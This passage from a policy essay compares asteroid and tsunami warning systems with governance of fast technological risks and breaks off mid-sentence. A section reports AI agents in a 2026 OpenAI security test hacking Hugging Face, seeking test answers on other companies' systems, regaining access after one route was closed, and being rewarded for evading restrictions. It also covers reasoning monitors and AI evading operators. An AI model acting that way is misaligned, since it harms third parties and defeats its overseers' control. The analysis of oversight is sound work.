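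Space Daily's *On January 27, 2025, asteroid 2024 YR4 crossed the 1% impact-probability threshold* (2026) argues that the warning was not a false alarm, even though an all-clear followed. That seems right, because the International Asteroid Warning Network (IAWN) had told governments that the asteroid would almost certainly miss. If IAWN's probabilities are accurate, about 99 in 100 warnings issued at a 1% probability should end in an all-clear.

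SMPAG met on 5 February and decided that it was too early to recommend a mission, although the asteroid had met the group's planning thresholds. Members wanted to use the remaining weeks of observation first. Waiting was a reasonable gamble, but the asteroid would fade from view around April or May 2025 and not return until mid-2028, four and a half years before the possible impact. If the probability had stayed at 3 per cent, governments would have had to choose between paying for a mission that was probably unnecessary and waiting three years for better data.

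They might not have had a spacecraft ready to send. NASA engineers later worked out that one launched in December 2025 could have reached the asteroid in February 2027. Brent Barbee, who led the analysis, told Borzych that nobody could currently prepare such a mission that quickly. The case is therefore good evidence that the warning system works, but we can learn little from it about whether a deflection would work.

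Borzych also found weaknesses in the warning system. Radar could have determined the orbit precisely at an early stage, but the asteroid was moving out of range of the only suitable radar, at Goldstone in California, when analysts recognised that it deserved attention. The more powerful radar at Arecibo in Puerto Rico, which collapsed in 2020, would probably have determined the orbit within days. In January wildfires closed the NASA laboratory that calculates the orbits, and one analyst continued the work from his home in Idaho. The European centres could have taken over from him, but few people anywhere are trained to do this work.

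A small chance remained that the asteroid would hit the Moon. IAWN's *2024 YR4* records that this chance had risen to 4.3 per cent by June 2025, but that new observations by the James Webb Space Telescope reduced it to zero in March 2026.

### Pushing an asteroid off course

A deflection changes an asteroid's speed slightly, so that it drifts further from its original path over time. If we ignore how orbits magnify a push, a change of 2 centimetres per second moves an asteroid about 6,300 kilometres off its path after ten years, roughly the radius of the Earth. With only one year left, the push has to be ten times as strong to move it as far. This is why it matters so much that surveys find asteroids early, and why waiting for certainty makes deflection harder.

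In September 2022 NASA tested the method by crashing a spacecraft called DART into Dimorphos, an asteroid 151 metres wide that circles a larger one, Didymos. Neither threatened the Earth. Astronomers could measure the effect from the ground by timing Dimorphos's orbit, which became about 33 minutes shorter. NASA had set 73 seconds as the minimum for success. The asteroid's speed changed by about 2.7 millimetres per second, partly because debris flying off the surface added to the push from the impact.

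The amount of debris an impact throws off depends on what the asteroid is made of, so engineers need to know what the impact did to Dimorphos before they can predict the effect on another asteroid. ESA's Hera spacecraft arrived in November 2026 to find out. Scientists had thought that DART might have left an enormous crater, changed the asteroid's shape or hardly altered it. The first images, which the Hera team presented in Berlin, show some of each. A crater the size of a stadium has flattened one face, while other areas covered in boulders look as they did just before the impact. Hera took these images from 25 to 30 kilometres away. It will now move closer and release two small satellites, which may try to land.

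DART showed that people can move an asteroid the size of the one it hit when they have years to prepare and can choose the target. Deflecting a larger asteroid, or one discovered late, might require several impacts or a nuclear explosion.

### Who would decide?

No treaty sets out who would decide whether to deflect an asteroid. *Planetary Defence Decision Tree* (Byers, Boley and Hook, 2023) describes the Space Mission Planning Advisory Group (SMPAG) as a body of 18 space agencies that works by consensus, so one member could block a recommendation. Governments would also be free to ignore any recommendation the group made. In practice, the few states able to launch a mission would probably decide, whether or not the asteroid was heading for them.

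The law gives those states little reason to help others. A legal working group of SMPAG (2021) concluded that a state has a duty to try to protect its own population, within its means, but no duty under international law to assist other states in any particular way. A state that tried to help could even have to pay compensation. Under the 1972 Liability Convention, the launching state must compensate for damage its spacecraft causes on the ground even if it took all reasonable care, and the group thought this would ordinarily include damage from an asteroid that a mission had diverted onto another country.

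Such a diversion could happen, because a push that is too weak only moves the point of impact. In a 2023 exercise, pushing an imaginary asteroid east required the smallest deflection to make it miss the Earth, but would have moved the impact point across African countries that were not previously in danger. Pushing it west required more than twice the deflection and would have moved the impact point across the Atlantic, the southern United States and Mexico. Byers and colleagues use the case to show that even the direction of a push is a political choice.

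The Limited Test Ban Treaty of 1963 forbids its parties any nuclear explosion in space, even to deflect an asteroid. The SMPAG lawyers thought a state might be excused for breaking the treaty if this were the only way to prevent a catastrophe. The UN Security Council could also authorise the explosion, unless one of its five permanent members vetoed it. The Council can act quickly when those members agree, as it did the day after the attacks of 11 September 2001. Johnson (2023), in *Security, Policy and Legal Challenges of Planetary Defense*, calls the present legal and political arrangements inadequate. They would be least adequate for an asteroid found only a few years before impact, because governments would have to settle these questions while engineers were already building the spacecraft.

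### How tsunami warnings work

Tsunami warning is possible because earthquake waves travel much faster than the sea. A tsunami's speed depends on the depth of the water:

v = √(g × h)

Here g is the acceleration due to gravity, 9.8 metres per second squared, and h is the depth in metres. In an ocean 4,000 metres deep, the wave moves at about 200 metres per second, or roughly 710 kilometres per hour. The first earthquake waves travel through the Earth's interior at around 8 kilometres per second. An instrument 1,000 kilometres from the earthquake registers it after about two minutes, while the tsunami takes nearly an hour and a half to get there.

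The Pacific Tsunami Warning Center in Hawaii dates from 1949, three years after a tsunami from Alaska struck the islands without warning and killed more than 150 people. Officers are on duty around the clock. When an earthquake triggers the alarm, they check its location, depth and magnitude and send a first bulletin according to fixed thresholds. For an undersea earthquake of magnitude 7.1 to 7.5, the bulletin covers coasts within 300 kilometres. From 7.6 to 7.8, it covers coasts within 1,000 kilometres, and at 7.9 or above, it covers every coast the wave could reach within three hours. The officers do not need anyone's permission to send the bulletin, so it is a form of pre-authorised action. They then refine the forecast using tide gauges and seabed pressure sensors, which can detect a tsunami only centimetres high in the open ocean.

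The centre advises, and national authorities decide whether to evacuate. The Japan Meteorological Agency aims to issue a warning about three minutes after a nearby earthquake. It cannot simulate the wave in that time, so it looks up the closest match in a library of simulations it ran beforehand. Broadcasters, sirens and mobile phones then carry the alert to the coast.

Even a three-minute wait for an alert can be too long for people near the earthquake, and an alert doesn't help people who don't know where to go. Drills teach people on the coast to treat strong or long shaking as the warning and to head uphill at once. The 2011 tsunami killed more than a thousand people in the Japanese city of Kamaishi, but nearly all of the city's roughly 3,000 schoolchildren, who had practised evacuating for years, survived.

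### The Indian Ocean and Kamchatka

On 26 December 2004 an earthquake of magnitude 9.1 struck off Sumatra at 7.59 a.m. local time. Tsunami warning officers in Hawaii sent a bulletin 15 minutes later. They estimated the magnitude at about 8.0 and correctly reported that there was no threat to the Pacific. The Indian Ocean had no regional warning system, and the officers had no sea-level readings from near the earthquake and no list of officials to call. The tsunami killed about 228,000 people in 14 countries.

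A warning could have saved many of the victims, though not all. The wave reached parts of Sumatra within 15 to 20 minutes, and well over half of the deaths were in Indonesia. But it took about two hours to reach Sri Lanka and India, where tens of thousands died, and around seven hours to reach Somalia, where it killed about 300. In Kenya, where officials had heard the news and cleared beaches, one person died. The island of Simeulue was among the first places hit and had no official warning. But its people had passed down the story of a tsunami in 1907 and ran for the hills when the ground shook. Only seven of about 78,000 died. Governments around the Indian Ocean then built the warning system it had lacked, and since 2011 centres in Australia, India and Indonesia have issued alerts for the whole region.

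The earthquake off Russia's Kamchatka peninsula on 30 July 2025 was almost as strong, at magnitude 8.8. It struck at 8.25 a.m. Japanese time. Twelve minutes later, Japan's agency issued an advisory for waves of up to 1 metre. Early estimates had put the magnitude near 8.0. The agency revised them and raised its forecast to 3 metres at 9.40 a.m., before the first waves arrived. Japanese authorities told about two million people to evacuate, and authorities elsewhere cleared coasts from Hawaii to Chile. The tsunami is not known to have killed anyone directly, but a woman in Japan died when her car went off a cliff during the evacuation.

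The difference is only partly due to the warnings, since few people live near the fault and the tsunami was much smaller on distant coasts. A better comparison is Severo-Kurilsk, a Russian town close to the earthquake. In 1952 a magnitude 9.0 earthquake in the same area sent a tsunami through the town and killed more than 2,000 people. The survivors rebuilt on higher ground, and the Soviet government set up a warning service. In 2025 the sea flooded the port again, but residents had moved uphill and nobody died.

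The highest wave measured in Japan in 2025 was about 1.3 metres, less than half the height the agency had warned of. Over-warning wastes working hours and can lead to deaths, like the one on the road, and it may make people slower to leave next time. But a wave of 1 metre can kill, and forecasting too small a wave is also dangerous, as Japan learned in 2011. The agency's first warning that year, three minutes after the earthquake, forecast waves of 3 metres for the coast of Iwate and 6 metres for Miyagi, because early readings had put the magnitude at 7.9. The actual magnitude was 9.0, and waves in some places exceeded 10 metres. About 18,500 people died or went missing, some of them probably because they thought they were safe behind sea walls. When an earthquake is too large to measure quickly, the agency now assumes the worst plausible case for that area and warns of a "huge" tsunami without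 giving a height.

### Why the same approach suits both

Officials can set thresholds for asteroids and tsunamis in advance because instruments measure the danger directly and the physics is well understood. Once astronomers know an orbit or seismologists know an earthquake's size and position, they can calculate what is likely to follow. Their estimates may be wrong, as those of Japan's forecasters were in 2011, but they know what to measure and can correct the estimates as more readings come in.

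Both types of programme also use past events to judge how often to expect impacts or tsunamis. Astronomers use craters, earlier explosions in the atmosphere and the asteroid catalogue to estimate how often objects of a given size hit the Earth. At an IAWN (2025) meeting, analysts described a 1 per cent chance of impact by an object the size of 2024 YR4 as a one-in-50-year event. Warnings may well become more common, since Borzych expects NEO Surveyor and a new observatory in Chile to find about ten times as many near-Earth objects as current telescopes do. The written record of tsunamis is often too short for such estimates. Few specialists expected a magnitude 9 earthquake off north-eastern Japan, although sand that a tsunami had carried far inland in 869 suggested that very large waves were possible there.

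Countries have good reason to share the measurements, because a single observatory or seismic network provides only some of the data needed, and sharing a warning takes the sender little effort. Open data also lets people check one another's work. The three asteroid centres compared their results before IAWN warned the UN, so a faulty observation from one centre would have stood out.

Most importantly, neither hazard changes in response to being monitored. Astronomers can publish an asteroid's predicted path without altering it, and tsunami centres can publish their warning thresholds, such as magnitude 7.1, without affecting which earthquakes occur. People do adapt to warnings, though. In the second half of the twentieth century, most warnings that led to evacuations in Hawaii preceded waves that did no serious damage, so forecasters have to persuade people to leave again the next time.

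## Why might these institutions fit fast technological risks poorly?

Outbreaks give health ministries regular practice, and asteroids and tsunamis don't change when people study them. Engineered pathogens, advanced AI and solar geoengineering may offer neither advantage. The argument that existing institutions fit such risks poorly combines six claims:

- Governments usually reform after a disaster, which is no use if the first disaster is final.
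- There is no base rate, meaning a record of how often such events have happened.
- A technological threat may adapt to the defence.
- Openness, which helps against natural hazards, can spread dangerous knowledge.
- Companies, rather than public agencies, hold the early signs of danger.
- Technology changes faster than rules.

Some of these claims hold up better than others, and a claim that is true of AI may be false of geoengineering.

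### Reform after disaster

Governments built the tsunami warning systems and rewrote the International Health Regulations only after people had died. Bostrom pointed out that nobody could learn from a catastrophe in this way if it left no survivors.

The search for asteroids is an exception, because Congress asked for it even though no asteroid is known to have killed large numbers of people. Members of Congress had craters as evidence, and in July 1994 astronomers watched pieces of a comet hit Jupiter. But the search was cheap and threatened nobody's business. Limiting a profitable technology before it has hurt anyone is much harder politically. The asteroid programme therefore shows that governments can act early, but it is weak evidence that they would do so against opposition.

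### The case for trial and error

In *Searching for Safety* (1988), the political scientist Aaron Wildavsky argued that trying to avoid every error is itself dangerous, because people become safer mainly by trying things, making mistakes and correcting them. Trials reveal dangers that nobody imagined, so a regulator who demands proof of safety before the first trial is asking for knowledge that often only trials can provide.

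Blocking trials also harms people. If a regulator delays a drug that would have worked, some patients die waiting for it, but nobody can say which ones. The victims of a harmful drug can be identified, so officials have more reason to fear approving a bad drug than delaying a good one. Old hazards also keep doing harm while their replacements wait for approval. In *Risk and Culture* (1982), Wildavsky and the anthropologist Mary Douglas added that suppressing a risk in one place often moves it to another, where people may be less used to dealing with it.

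This reasoning has merit for all three technologies. Research on dangerous viruses can help people make vaccines, and AI can help defenders find security flaws before attackers do. If nobody ever tests solar geoengineering on a small scale, a government that turns to it in desperation will know little about its side effects.

But Wildavsky's method is to accept small dangers to avoid large ones, so it works only if the errors are small enough to survive. Barnett and Scher (2025), in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, argue that nobody should build AI systems that could cause extinction until there is justified confidence in a good outcome. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit in Berkeley that expects the present course of AI development to end in catastrophe. They think gaining this confidence could take decades of research, and they count slower benefits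 from AI among the drawbacks of waiting. Researchers probably couldn't gain it without any trials, so they would presumably have to learn from weaker systems.

Both positions therefore depend on how much people can learn about large failures from small ones. Seismologists learn from small earthquakes, which are far more common than great ones. If technological disasters follow the same pattern, people will see many minor accidents before a catastrophe and can correct their mistakes in time.

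Geoengineering might well follow this pattern, because interrupting a programme in its early years would cause only a small jump in temperature, which scientists could study. An attack with an engineered pathogen might not follow it, because the attackers would keep their failures secret. AI is the hardest case to judge. Minor failures are already common, but a system that behaves well while it is weak might fail in a new way once it can evade its operators.

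### When near misses lead to reform

Small failures help only if people act on them. On several space shuttle flights before 1986, hot gas damaged the rubber seals in the booster rockets. The shuttle returned safely each time, and managers came to regard the damage as acceptable. The night before the launch of *Challenger* in January 1986, engineers at the company that made the boosters warned that cold weather would make the seals less reliable. Their managers overruled them. The seals failed, and seven astronauts died.

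In other cases the warning does not reach the people who need it. In September 1977 a valve stuck open at the Davis-Besse nuclear plant in Ohio, and the operators misread the situation and cut back the emergency cooling. The reactor was running at low power and suffered no damage. An engineer at the manufacturer urged colleagues to alert other plants, but no warning reached the operators at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania. In March 1979 a similar valve stuck open there, the operators made the same mistake, and part of the reactor core melted.

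The Cuban missile crisis of October 1962 led to reform. Within a year, the United States and the Soviet Union had set up a direct line between their leaders and signed the Limited Test Ban Treaty. Kennedy and Khrushchev had both seen how close they came to war, and they had the power to make such changes.

A near miss seems to make people complacent when they credit their safeguards for the good outcome, as the shuttle managers did. It is more likely to lead to reform when they credit luck, and when those who understand the danger can change the rules or reach someone who can. Three well-known cases cannot establish a general rule, but they suggest that people may not use a second chance even when they get one.

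### Estimating what has never happened

Officials who have no base rate for a risk must rely on expert judgement. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) points out that the *Challenger* engineers had no large statistical trials either, and that people who manage risks must often work with rough and disputed probabilities. If doing nothing is itself a choice, officials cannot wait for better estimates.

Expert judgement can be very rough. Beckstead and Ord describe a 2012 survey that asked the 100 most-cited AI researchers about the long-term effects of machines that could do most human jobs. Only 29 replied, and the median respondent put the chance of an outcome as bad as existential catastrophe at 8 per cent. Three years earlier, a panel of about 20 leading researchers had been sceptical that people would lose control of intelligent machines on a large scale. Beckstead and Ord did not trust either result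 very far, partly because knowing how to build AI does not make someone an expert in forecasting its effects.

A precise calculation can mislead officials too. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, start from the fact that experts who calculate the probability of a disaster do so on the assumption that their own argument is sound. To find the actual probability, one has to allow for the chance that it is not:

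P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | not A) × P(not A)

Here X is the disaster and A means that the argument is sound. The figure in a safety report is P(X | A), the probability of the disaster if the argument is sound.

Suppose a report puts the risk of a disaster at 1 in a billion. The argument looks solid, so we give it only a 1-in-1,000 chance of containing a serious flaw. If it is flawed, disaster is still unlikely, say 1 in 1,000. Multiplying the two chances gives a risk of about 1 in a million, which is a thousand times the report's figure, and adding that figure barely changes the total.

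A 1-in-1,000 chance of a flaw may be optimistic. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that journals would retract between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 biomedical papers if all of them faced the scrutiny that papers in leading journals do. Many seriously flawed papers are never retracted. Physicists may make fewer errors than medical researchers, but they would have to make vastly fewer for a figure such as 1 in a billion to be taken at face value.

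### The collider reviews

Particle colliders, which smash particles together at close to the speed of light, have tested this reasoning in practice. Some people feared that a collision could destroy the Earth. For the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider in New York, one concern was "strange matter", a hypothetical substance that might convert ordinary matter into more of itself. An influential analysis put the risk below 2 in a billion per year of operation.

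That calculation took about 30 steps. If each step had a 1-in-10,000 chance of error, the argument had about a 0.3 per cent chance of being wrong, which is more than a million times the risk it was meant to measure.

The argument did have a flaw. It relied on the fact that cosmic rays, which are particles from space, have caused similar collisions for billions of years without destroying the Earth or the stars. In 2005 Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom pointed out that people can only find themselves on a planet that has survived, so the Earth's survival is weaker evidence than it seems. Their corrected estimate was below 1 in a trillion per year, lower than the original, so the flaw had not hidden a real danger. But the collider had been running for five years before anyone corrected the flaw.

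The Large Hadron Collider near Geneva raised fears of microscopic black holes that might swallow the Earth. In 2008, Steven Giddings and Michelangelo Mangano answered with three arguments, each meant to hold if the previous one failed. First, according to several physical theories, such black holes should evaporate at once. Second, if they did not evaporate, they would probably keep an electric charge. Cosmic rays would already have made charged black holes like these, and the Earth would have stopped them long ago, unharmed. Third, if the black holes were stable and uncharged, they would either need longer than the Earth's natural lifetime to consume it, or would already have destroyed dense stars that astronomers can still see.

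Ord and colleagues praised this layered approach because several independent arguments are less likely to fail together. But they did not think the safety review should settle the question. They took 1,000 expected deaths as an illustrative limit and assumed a 1-in-10,000 chance that the review was flawed. With 6.5 billion lives at stake, staying within that limit would require the chance of disaster, if the review was flawed, to be below 0.15 per cent. They saw no good argument that it was that low.

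This is the weakest point of their case because, as they admit, nobody knows the chance of disaster given a flaw. If someone puts it at 1 in a billion instead, the risk becomes negligible again. The formula cannot settle whether the collider was safe, but it does make very small published probabilities much less informative. According to *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017), physicists never published a figure for a black-hole disaster, but Mangano spoke at a conference of a probability below 10^-40; the chance of a mistake somewhere in the physics is far larger.

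Ord and colleagues also argued that although uncertainty might lower an ordinary risk estimate as easily as raise it, almost any correction to an estimate already close to zero would raise it. They conceded that their own argument could be wrong too, but even if there were a 90 per cent chance of this, the risk in the example would be about 1 in 10 million, still a hundred times the report's figure.

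They advise having independent teams repeat the calculations and a separate "red team" try to demonstrate the danger while the main team assesses it. This advice would suit any institution that reviews such risks. Mangano worked at CERN, the laboratory that built the collider, which doesn't make his arguments wrong but is a good reason to want reviewers from elsewhere.

The colliders also had something close to a base rate, since similar collisions had occurred in nature for billions of years. Volcanic eruptions provide a partial comparison for geoengineering, because they cool the planet for a year or two by putting sulphate into the high atmosphere, but no eruption resembles a programme that runs for decades and then stops. We can learn something from natural epidemics about how an engineered pathogen would spread, but much less about how often somebody will release one. Advanced AI has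 no natural counterpart, so the claim that no base rate exists is strongest for AI.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI's AI agents broke into the computers of Hugging Face, which runs a platform for sharing AI models and datasets. Agents are AI systems that carry out tasks with little human direction. OpenAI was testing how well its models could find and use security flaws, with fewer safeguards than in its public products. Some agents looked for the test's answers on other companies' systems. The dates below come mainly from OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026).

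| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| Late May | An OpenAI team notices unauthorised messages and internet access by agents |
| 27 June | A security alert leads to the same activity, but staff let the test continue |
| 5–8 July | OpenAI's security team closes one route, and agents find another |
| 11–13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face's servers and spread through its systems |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announces the attack without knowing whose agents were responsible |
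| 19–20 July | OpenAI's monitoring raises an alert, and staff connect the agents to the attack |
| 21 July | OpenAI informs the public |

Hugging Face, the victim, noticed the attack first. Its AI-assisted monitoring flagged the intrusion, according to its *Security incident disclosure* (2026). The company removed the intruders, rebuilt the affected machines and told the police, but it could defend only its own systems. Only OpenAI could switch the agents off, and it did not yet know that they were involved. Neither company's account mentions a government agency helping to stop the attack.

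The intruding agents took about a day, over a weekend, to go from first running their own commands on Hugging Face's servers to having extensive control over several groups of machines. Hugging Face used AI to analyse more than 17,000 recorded actions in hours. This work would usually have taken days, so people reading the records by hand would have fallen far behind.

Yet there were more than six weeks to act between late May, when a team at OpenAI noticed the first signs, and the break-in. Even the 27 June alert, reported in Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), came two weeks before the break-in. According to OpenAI, the people who responded to the problems in early July did not know what the other team had seen, or did not understand its importance. In Congo, too, most of the delay in 2026 came before anyone recognised the outbreak.

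Better monitoring might have helped. OpenAI already had a system that monitors its models' written reasoning, but had not switched it on for these tests. The company estimates that the system's current version would have alerted staff more than a day before the break-in. This estimate may be too favourable, because OpenAI has since learned what to look for. Even a day's warning is useful only if somebody on duty has the authority to stop the test.

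The incident did leave a second chance, because both companies could repair their systems and investigate after the agents gained access to five customer datasets at Hugging Face. OpenAI called the attack a "warning shot". It paused one kind of training for its latest models, and its largest planned training run was still on hold in late August. It also made new rules on who may stop a test and when, and required monitoring for more of its training and testing. Anthropic and Meta also revealed that their models had hacked real systems during testing.

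OpenAI's responses fit the pattern of earlier near misses. In June, when nobody outside the company had suffered visible harm, staff decided the test could continue. In July, when there was a victim and public attention, the company changed its rules within weeks. It is too early to tell whether the changes will last. OpenAI cautions that future incidents may not resemble this one, so learning from it may not prepare anyone for a worse case.

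### Threats that adapt

Natural pathogens also adapt to defences. Bacteria evolve resistance to antibiotics, and viruses change in ways that help them escape vaccines. This happens through mutation and selection, whereas a human attacker can study a defence and plan around it. Someone planning to release a pathogen could look for gaps like the one in Bunia, where the standard Ebola test missed Bundibugyo virus.

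The July incident is evidence that AI agents can also find ways around a defence. OpenAI's security team fixed one problem, and within days agents had restored their access by other means. OpenAI found that its own training may have encouraged this behaviour, because some models had earned rewards after getting round restrictions.

However, some of the agents declined to take part, and others got in one another's way. They seem to have been trying to score well on a test. A system trying to avoid discovery might have been much harder to catch.

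Solar geoengineering is different because particles in the high atmosphere do not react to being observed. Governments that deploy them might hide their plans, but satellites would detect a programme large enough to change the climate. Institutions for geoengineering could therefore use published thresholds much as tsunami centres do, while those for AI and deliberate pandemics would have to expect people or AI systems to try to evade such thresholds.

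### Dangerous knowledge

Publishing research on making a pathogen worse could do harm, whereas publishing an asteroid's orbit harms nobody and publishing the Bundibugyo genome sped up testing. After the Australian mousepox accident of 2001, a team led by Mark Buller raised the modified virus's fatality rate in mice to 100 per cent. In the same project, the team found treatments that protected the mice.

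The dispute was sharper over H5N1 bird flu, which scientists altered so that it could spread through the air between ferrets. Beckstead and Ord summarise both positions. Supporters think the experiments have helped with vaccines and taught health agencies which changes in wild viruses to watch for. Critics reply that the work does little for vaccines, and that laboratories often sequence samples of natural flu too late for the findings to help with surveillance. Mutations also affect one another, so a change that is dangerous in one strain may not be in another. If the critics are right, the research creates danger for little benefit.

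Secrecy can also hinder defenders, as Hugging Face found. When its staff asked leading commercial AI models to analyse the attack, the models' safeguards blocked the requests because they could not tell a defender from an attacker. The staff instead used an openly available model from China, which they could run on their own machines. Attackers can use the same openly available models. The episode illustrates Wildavsky's warning that a precaution in one place can create a risk in another.

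Computer security researchers who discover a flaw usually tell the software's maker first and publish the details after there has been time to fix it. OpenAI did this with the maker of the software its agents had exploited. The method is much less useful in biology, because openness is more dangerous the longer a defence takes to build. A company can send a repair to millions of computers in a day, but nobody can vaccinate millions of people that quickly.

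### Early signs inside companies

OpenAI's staff were the first to notice trouble in 2026, and the public learned of it almost two months later. Astronomers face no comparable problem. Governments sometimes keep quiet about outbreaks, and companies have similar reasons to protect their reputations. But WHO can pick up rumours of an outbreak, while few outsiders can see what happens in an AI company's tests.

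California had tried to address this with SB 53, a 2025 law that lets leading AI companies design their own safety practices but requires them to disclose evidence about the risks, which public bodies can then check. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026), a report from the Carnegie Endowment, defends this approach, arguing that companies hold much of the technical expertise. But *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) reports that the state decided the July attack did not meet the law's threshold for reporting an incident. Companies may therefore not have to report the events that officials most need to know about.

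Outside investigators gained some access. Two people from METR, which evaluates AI systems, and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, worked at OpenAI's offices for six days in total, according to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* lists what METR thinks such investigators need, including the ability to run the models themselves, complete records of what the agents did, and interviews with staff. OpenAI agreed to let the investigators in, but a company with more to hide might refuse.

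The claim about companies is strongest for AI, but even there, victims and other outsiders can supply early signs. Hugging Face, for example, detected the attack before OpenAI did. The first sign of an engineered pathogen might come from the laboratory that made it or, as in Congo, from a clinic with unexplained deaths. Governments would still need their disease surveillance, and would have to add a way to hear from laboratories.

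### Rules that lag behind technology

Rules on fast-moving dangers take years to make. The amendments to the International Health Regulations took effect more than five and a half years after WHO declared COVID-19 an emergency. The new rules still made sense because viruses had not changed much in kind by then, but AI changes far more in five years. *Trust but Verify* notes that dangers still hypothetical when California passed SB 53 had become documented incidents within about a year.

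Passing rules sooner does not fully solve the problem, because officials who act early may lock in a bad rule, though waiting leaves people exposed. SB 53 was meant to ease this dilemma by producing evidence for later laws, so its reporting threshold is especially unfortunate.

Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, describe the problem as a gap:

G(t) = C_AI(t) − C_control(t)

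Here C_AI stands for the relevant capabilities of AI systems, and C_control for people's ability to understand, monitor and interrupt them. The gap widens if C_AI grows faster than C_control. Control may still be adequate after the gap widens, if the safeguards started with plenty of margin, and people may be unsafe even if the gap stays the same. Nobody can measure the two quantities on a common scale, so the equation describes the concern but is not evidence for it.

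Older and more general laws can cover some of what specific rules miss. On 16 November 2026, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over the July attack under the state's Unfair Competition Law and public nuisance, a broad doctrine covering harm to rights the community shares. According to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026), the state alleges that about 700 agents attacked Hugging Face over roughly two and a half days, and that OpenAI acknowledged more than 80 incidents of lost control to investigators but made only 27 public. If that is true, nobody outside the company could learn from most of the near misses.

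California calls the attack "entirely foreseeable", according to *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (Huo, 2026). The state also accuses OpenAI of obstructing its investigations, according to *California sues OpenAI over AI agents' summer hacking spree* (Johnson, 2026). *California Sues OpenAI Over Hugging Face Attack* (Bot Mutiny, 2026) quotes OpenAI's reply that the suit singles it out over a problem every major AI laboratory has identified. The disclosures by Anthropic and Meta lend some support to this, but a shared problem does not excuse a company that ignored its own warnings. No court has yet ruled on the allegations.

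OpenAI had already asked California in August to strengthen SB 53, a law it had previously opposed, as Constantin (2026) notes in *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*. This follows the familiar pattern of reform after a disaster, although this disaster was small.

In the lawsuit, the state seeks orders to end the alleged practices, the surrender of any profits from them, and penalties of $2,500 for each violation by each defendant. The prospect of such penalties may make companies more careful. But the state filed its case four months after an attack that lasted less than three days, and a judgment could take years. A court also could not compensate victims or change a company's conduct if neither survived the harm.

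## How can institutions act within minutes or hours without doing harm?

Lawsuits are too slow to stop an attack like the one on Hugging Face. An institution that has to respond within hours must make most of its decisions in advance, so that when an alarm comes, somebody only has to check whether the agreed conditions are met. This saves time because fewer people have a say, and every method takes control away from someone.

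### Ways to save time

Automatic triggers are the fastest method. Japan's high-speed trains brake automatically when seismometers detect a strong earthquake, because a driver would react too late. But people who install such a trigger give up the chance to judge each case, and they have to keep its threshold up to date. After US share prices fell by more than a fifth in one day in October 1987, the exchanges agreed to halt all trading whenever the Dow Jones share index dropped by a fixed number of points. As share prices rose, that number of points came to represent a smaller percentage fall. The exchanges raised the trigger in January 1997, but the first halt, that October, still came after a drop of only about 4.5 per cent. The market had fallen that far on 11 earlier days since 1945, according to the *Report of the Market-Wide Circuit Breaker (“MWCB”) Working Group* (2021), which exchanges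 and trading firms wrote at the request of the US markets regulator, the Securities and Exchange Commission.

With pre-authorised action, a person checks that the agreed condition exists and then acts without asking permission, as officers in Hawaii do when they send the first tsunami bulletin. Superiors approve the action before they know the circumstances and give up the power to refuse it in a particular case, so the method works best for actions that are easy to reverse.

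Delegation goes further, because it lets a duty officer act on judgement even when no agreed condition applies. Senior officials can then no longer ensure that their institution acts consistently, because the outcome depends on who is on duty and what that person knows. For example, more authority would have done little to help the OpenAI staff who dealt with the agents in early July 2026, because another team's earlier warning signs had not reached them.

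Standing funds let an institution spend money before donors or a parliament have met. WHO set up a contingency fund in 2015, after the West African Ebola epidemic, and can release money from it within about a day. Its donors give up the right to approve each use. In 2017, the World Bank tried to keep tighter control by launching a pandemic insurance scheme that paid out only when an outbreak met published conditions on deaths, spread and duration. Ebola killed more than 2,000 people in Congo between 2018 and 2020, but the insurance paid nothing because too few people had died in a second country. The scheme released about $196 million for COVID-19 in April 2020, roughly eleven weeks after WHO declared an emergency.

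Exercises save time by revealing mistakes before an emergency. While preparing a joint test in 2019, US exchanges found that they had different plans for reopening the morning after a day-long halt, and later agreed on a common procedure. But exercises take up working time and make people more likely to do what they have practised even when the situation calls for something else. Somebody may also mistake an exercise for a real event, as happened at the US missile warning centre in 1979.

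### When to act on an alarm

Suppose that acting on an alarm costs C whether or not the threat is real, and averts a loss L if it is. If the threat is real with probability p, doing nothing has an expected cost of p × L, while acting costs C. Acting is therefore cheaper on average when

p × L > C, which means p > C / L

If C is $10 billion and L is $10 trillion, the threshold is 0.1 per cent. An alarm at that threshold is false 999 times in 1,000. Officials who acted on 1,000 such alarms would spend $10 trillion and avert one loss of $10 trillion, so they would break even. Acting on alarms that are more likely to be true would leave them better off.

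The threshold depends on these assumptions. If the action averts only half the loss, the probability must be twice as high, 0.2 per cent, to justify it. If an equally effective first step costs $1 billion, a probability of 0.01 per cent is enough. C may also leave out the trust people lose in warnings after each false alarm. After hundreds of false alarms, the action might avert much less than L.

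The rule also compares acting now with never acting, which leaves out the option of waiting. If officials have time to wait, they may do better to collect more evidence first, as the space agencies did with asteroid 2024 YR4. They have that time much less often when a threat doubles every hour.

The rule fails when L is infinite, as in Taleb and colleagues' account of ruin. C/L is then zero, so officials would have to act on every alarm, however unlikely the threat.

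An enormous but finite L has almost the same effect. In *Democratising Risk*, Cremer and Kemp (2024) criticise Bostrom for arguing that cutting existential risk by a billionth of a billionth of a percentage point could be worth far more than a billion human lives. They compare this to Pascal's mugging, a thought experiment in which a stranger claims to be a wizard and promises 1,000 quadrillion happy days in exchange for a wallet. The claim is almost certainly false, but the reward is so large that, even multiplied by a tiny probability, it outweighs the loss of the wallet.

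Cremer and Kemp suggest that researchers first ask whether a danger is plausible enough to deserve attention. The test is crude, and whoever applies it could dismiss a real danger. But without a test like this, the person who describes the worst catastrophe could get an institution to do almost anything.

A response that nobody can undo causes a different problem. Let R be the additional loss that the response causes if the alarm is false. Officials who act then pay C, and also R with probability 1 − p, so they should act only when

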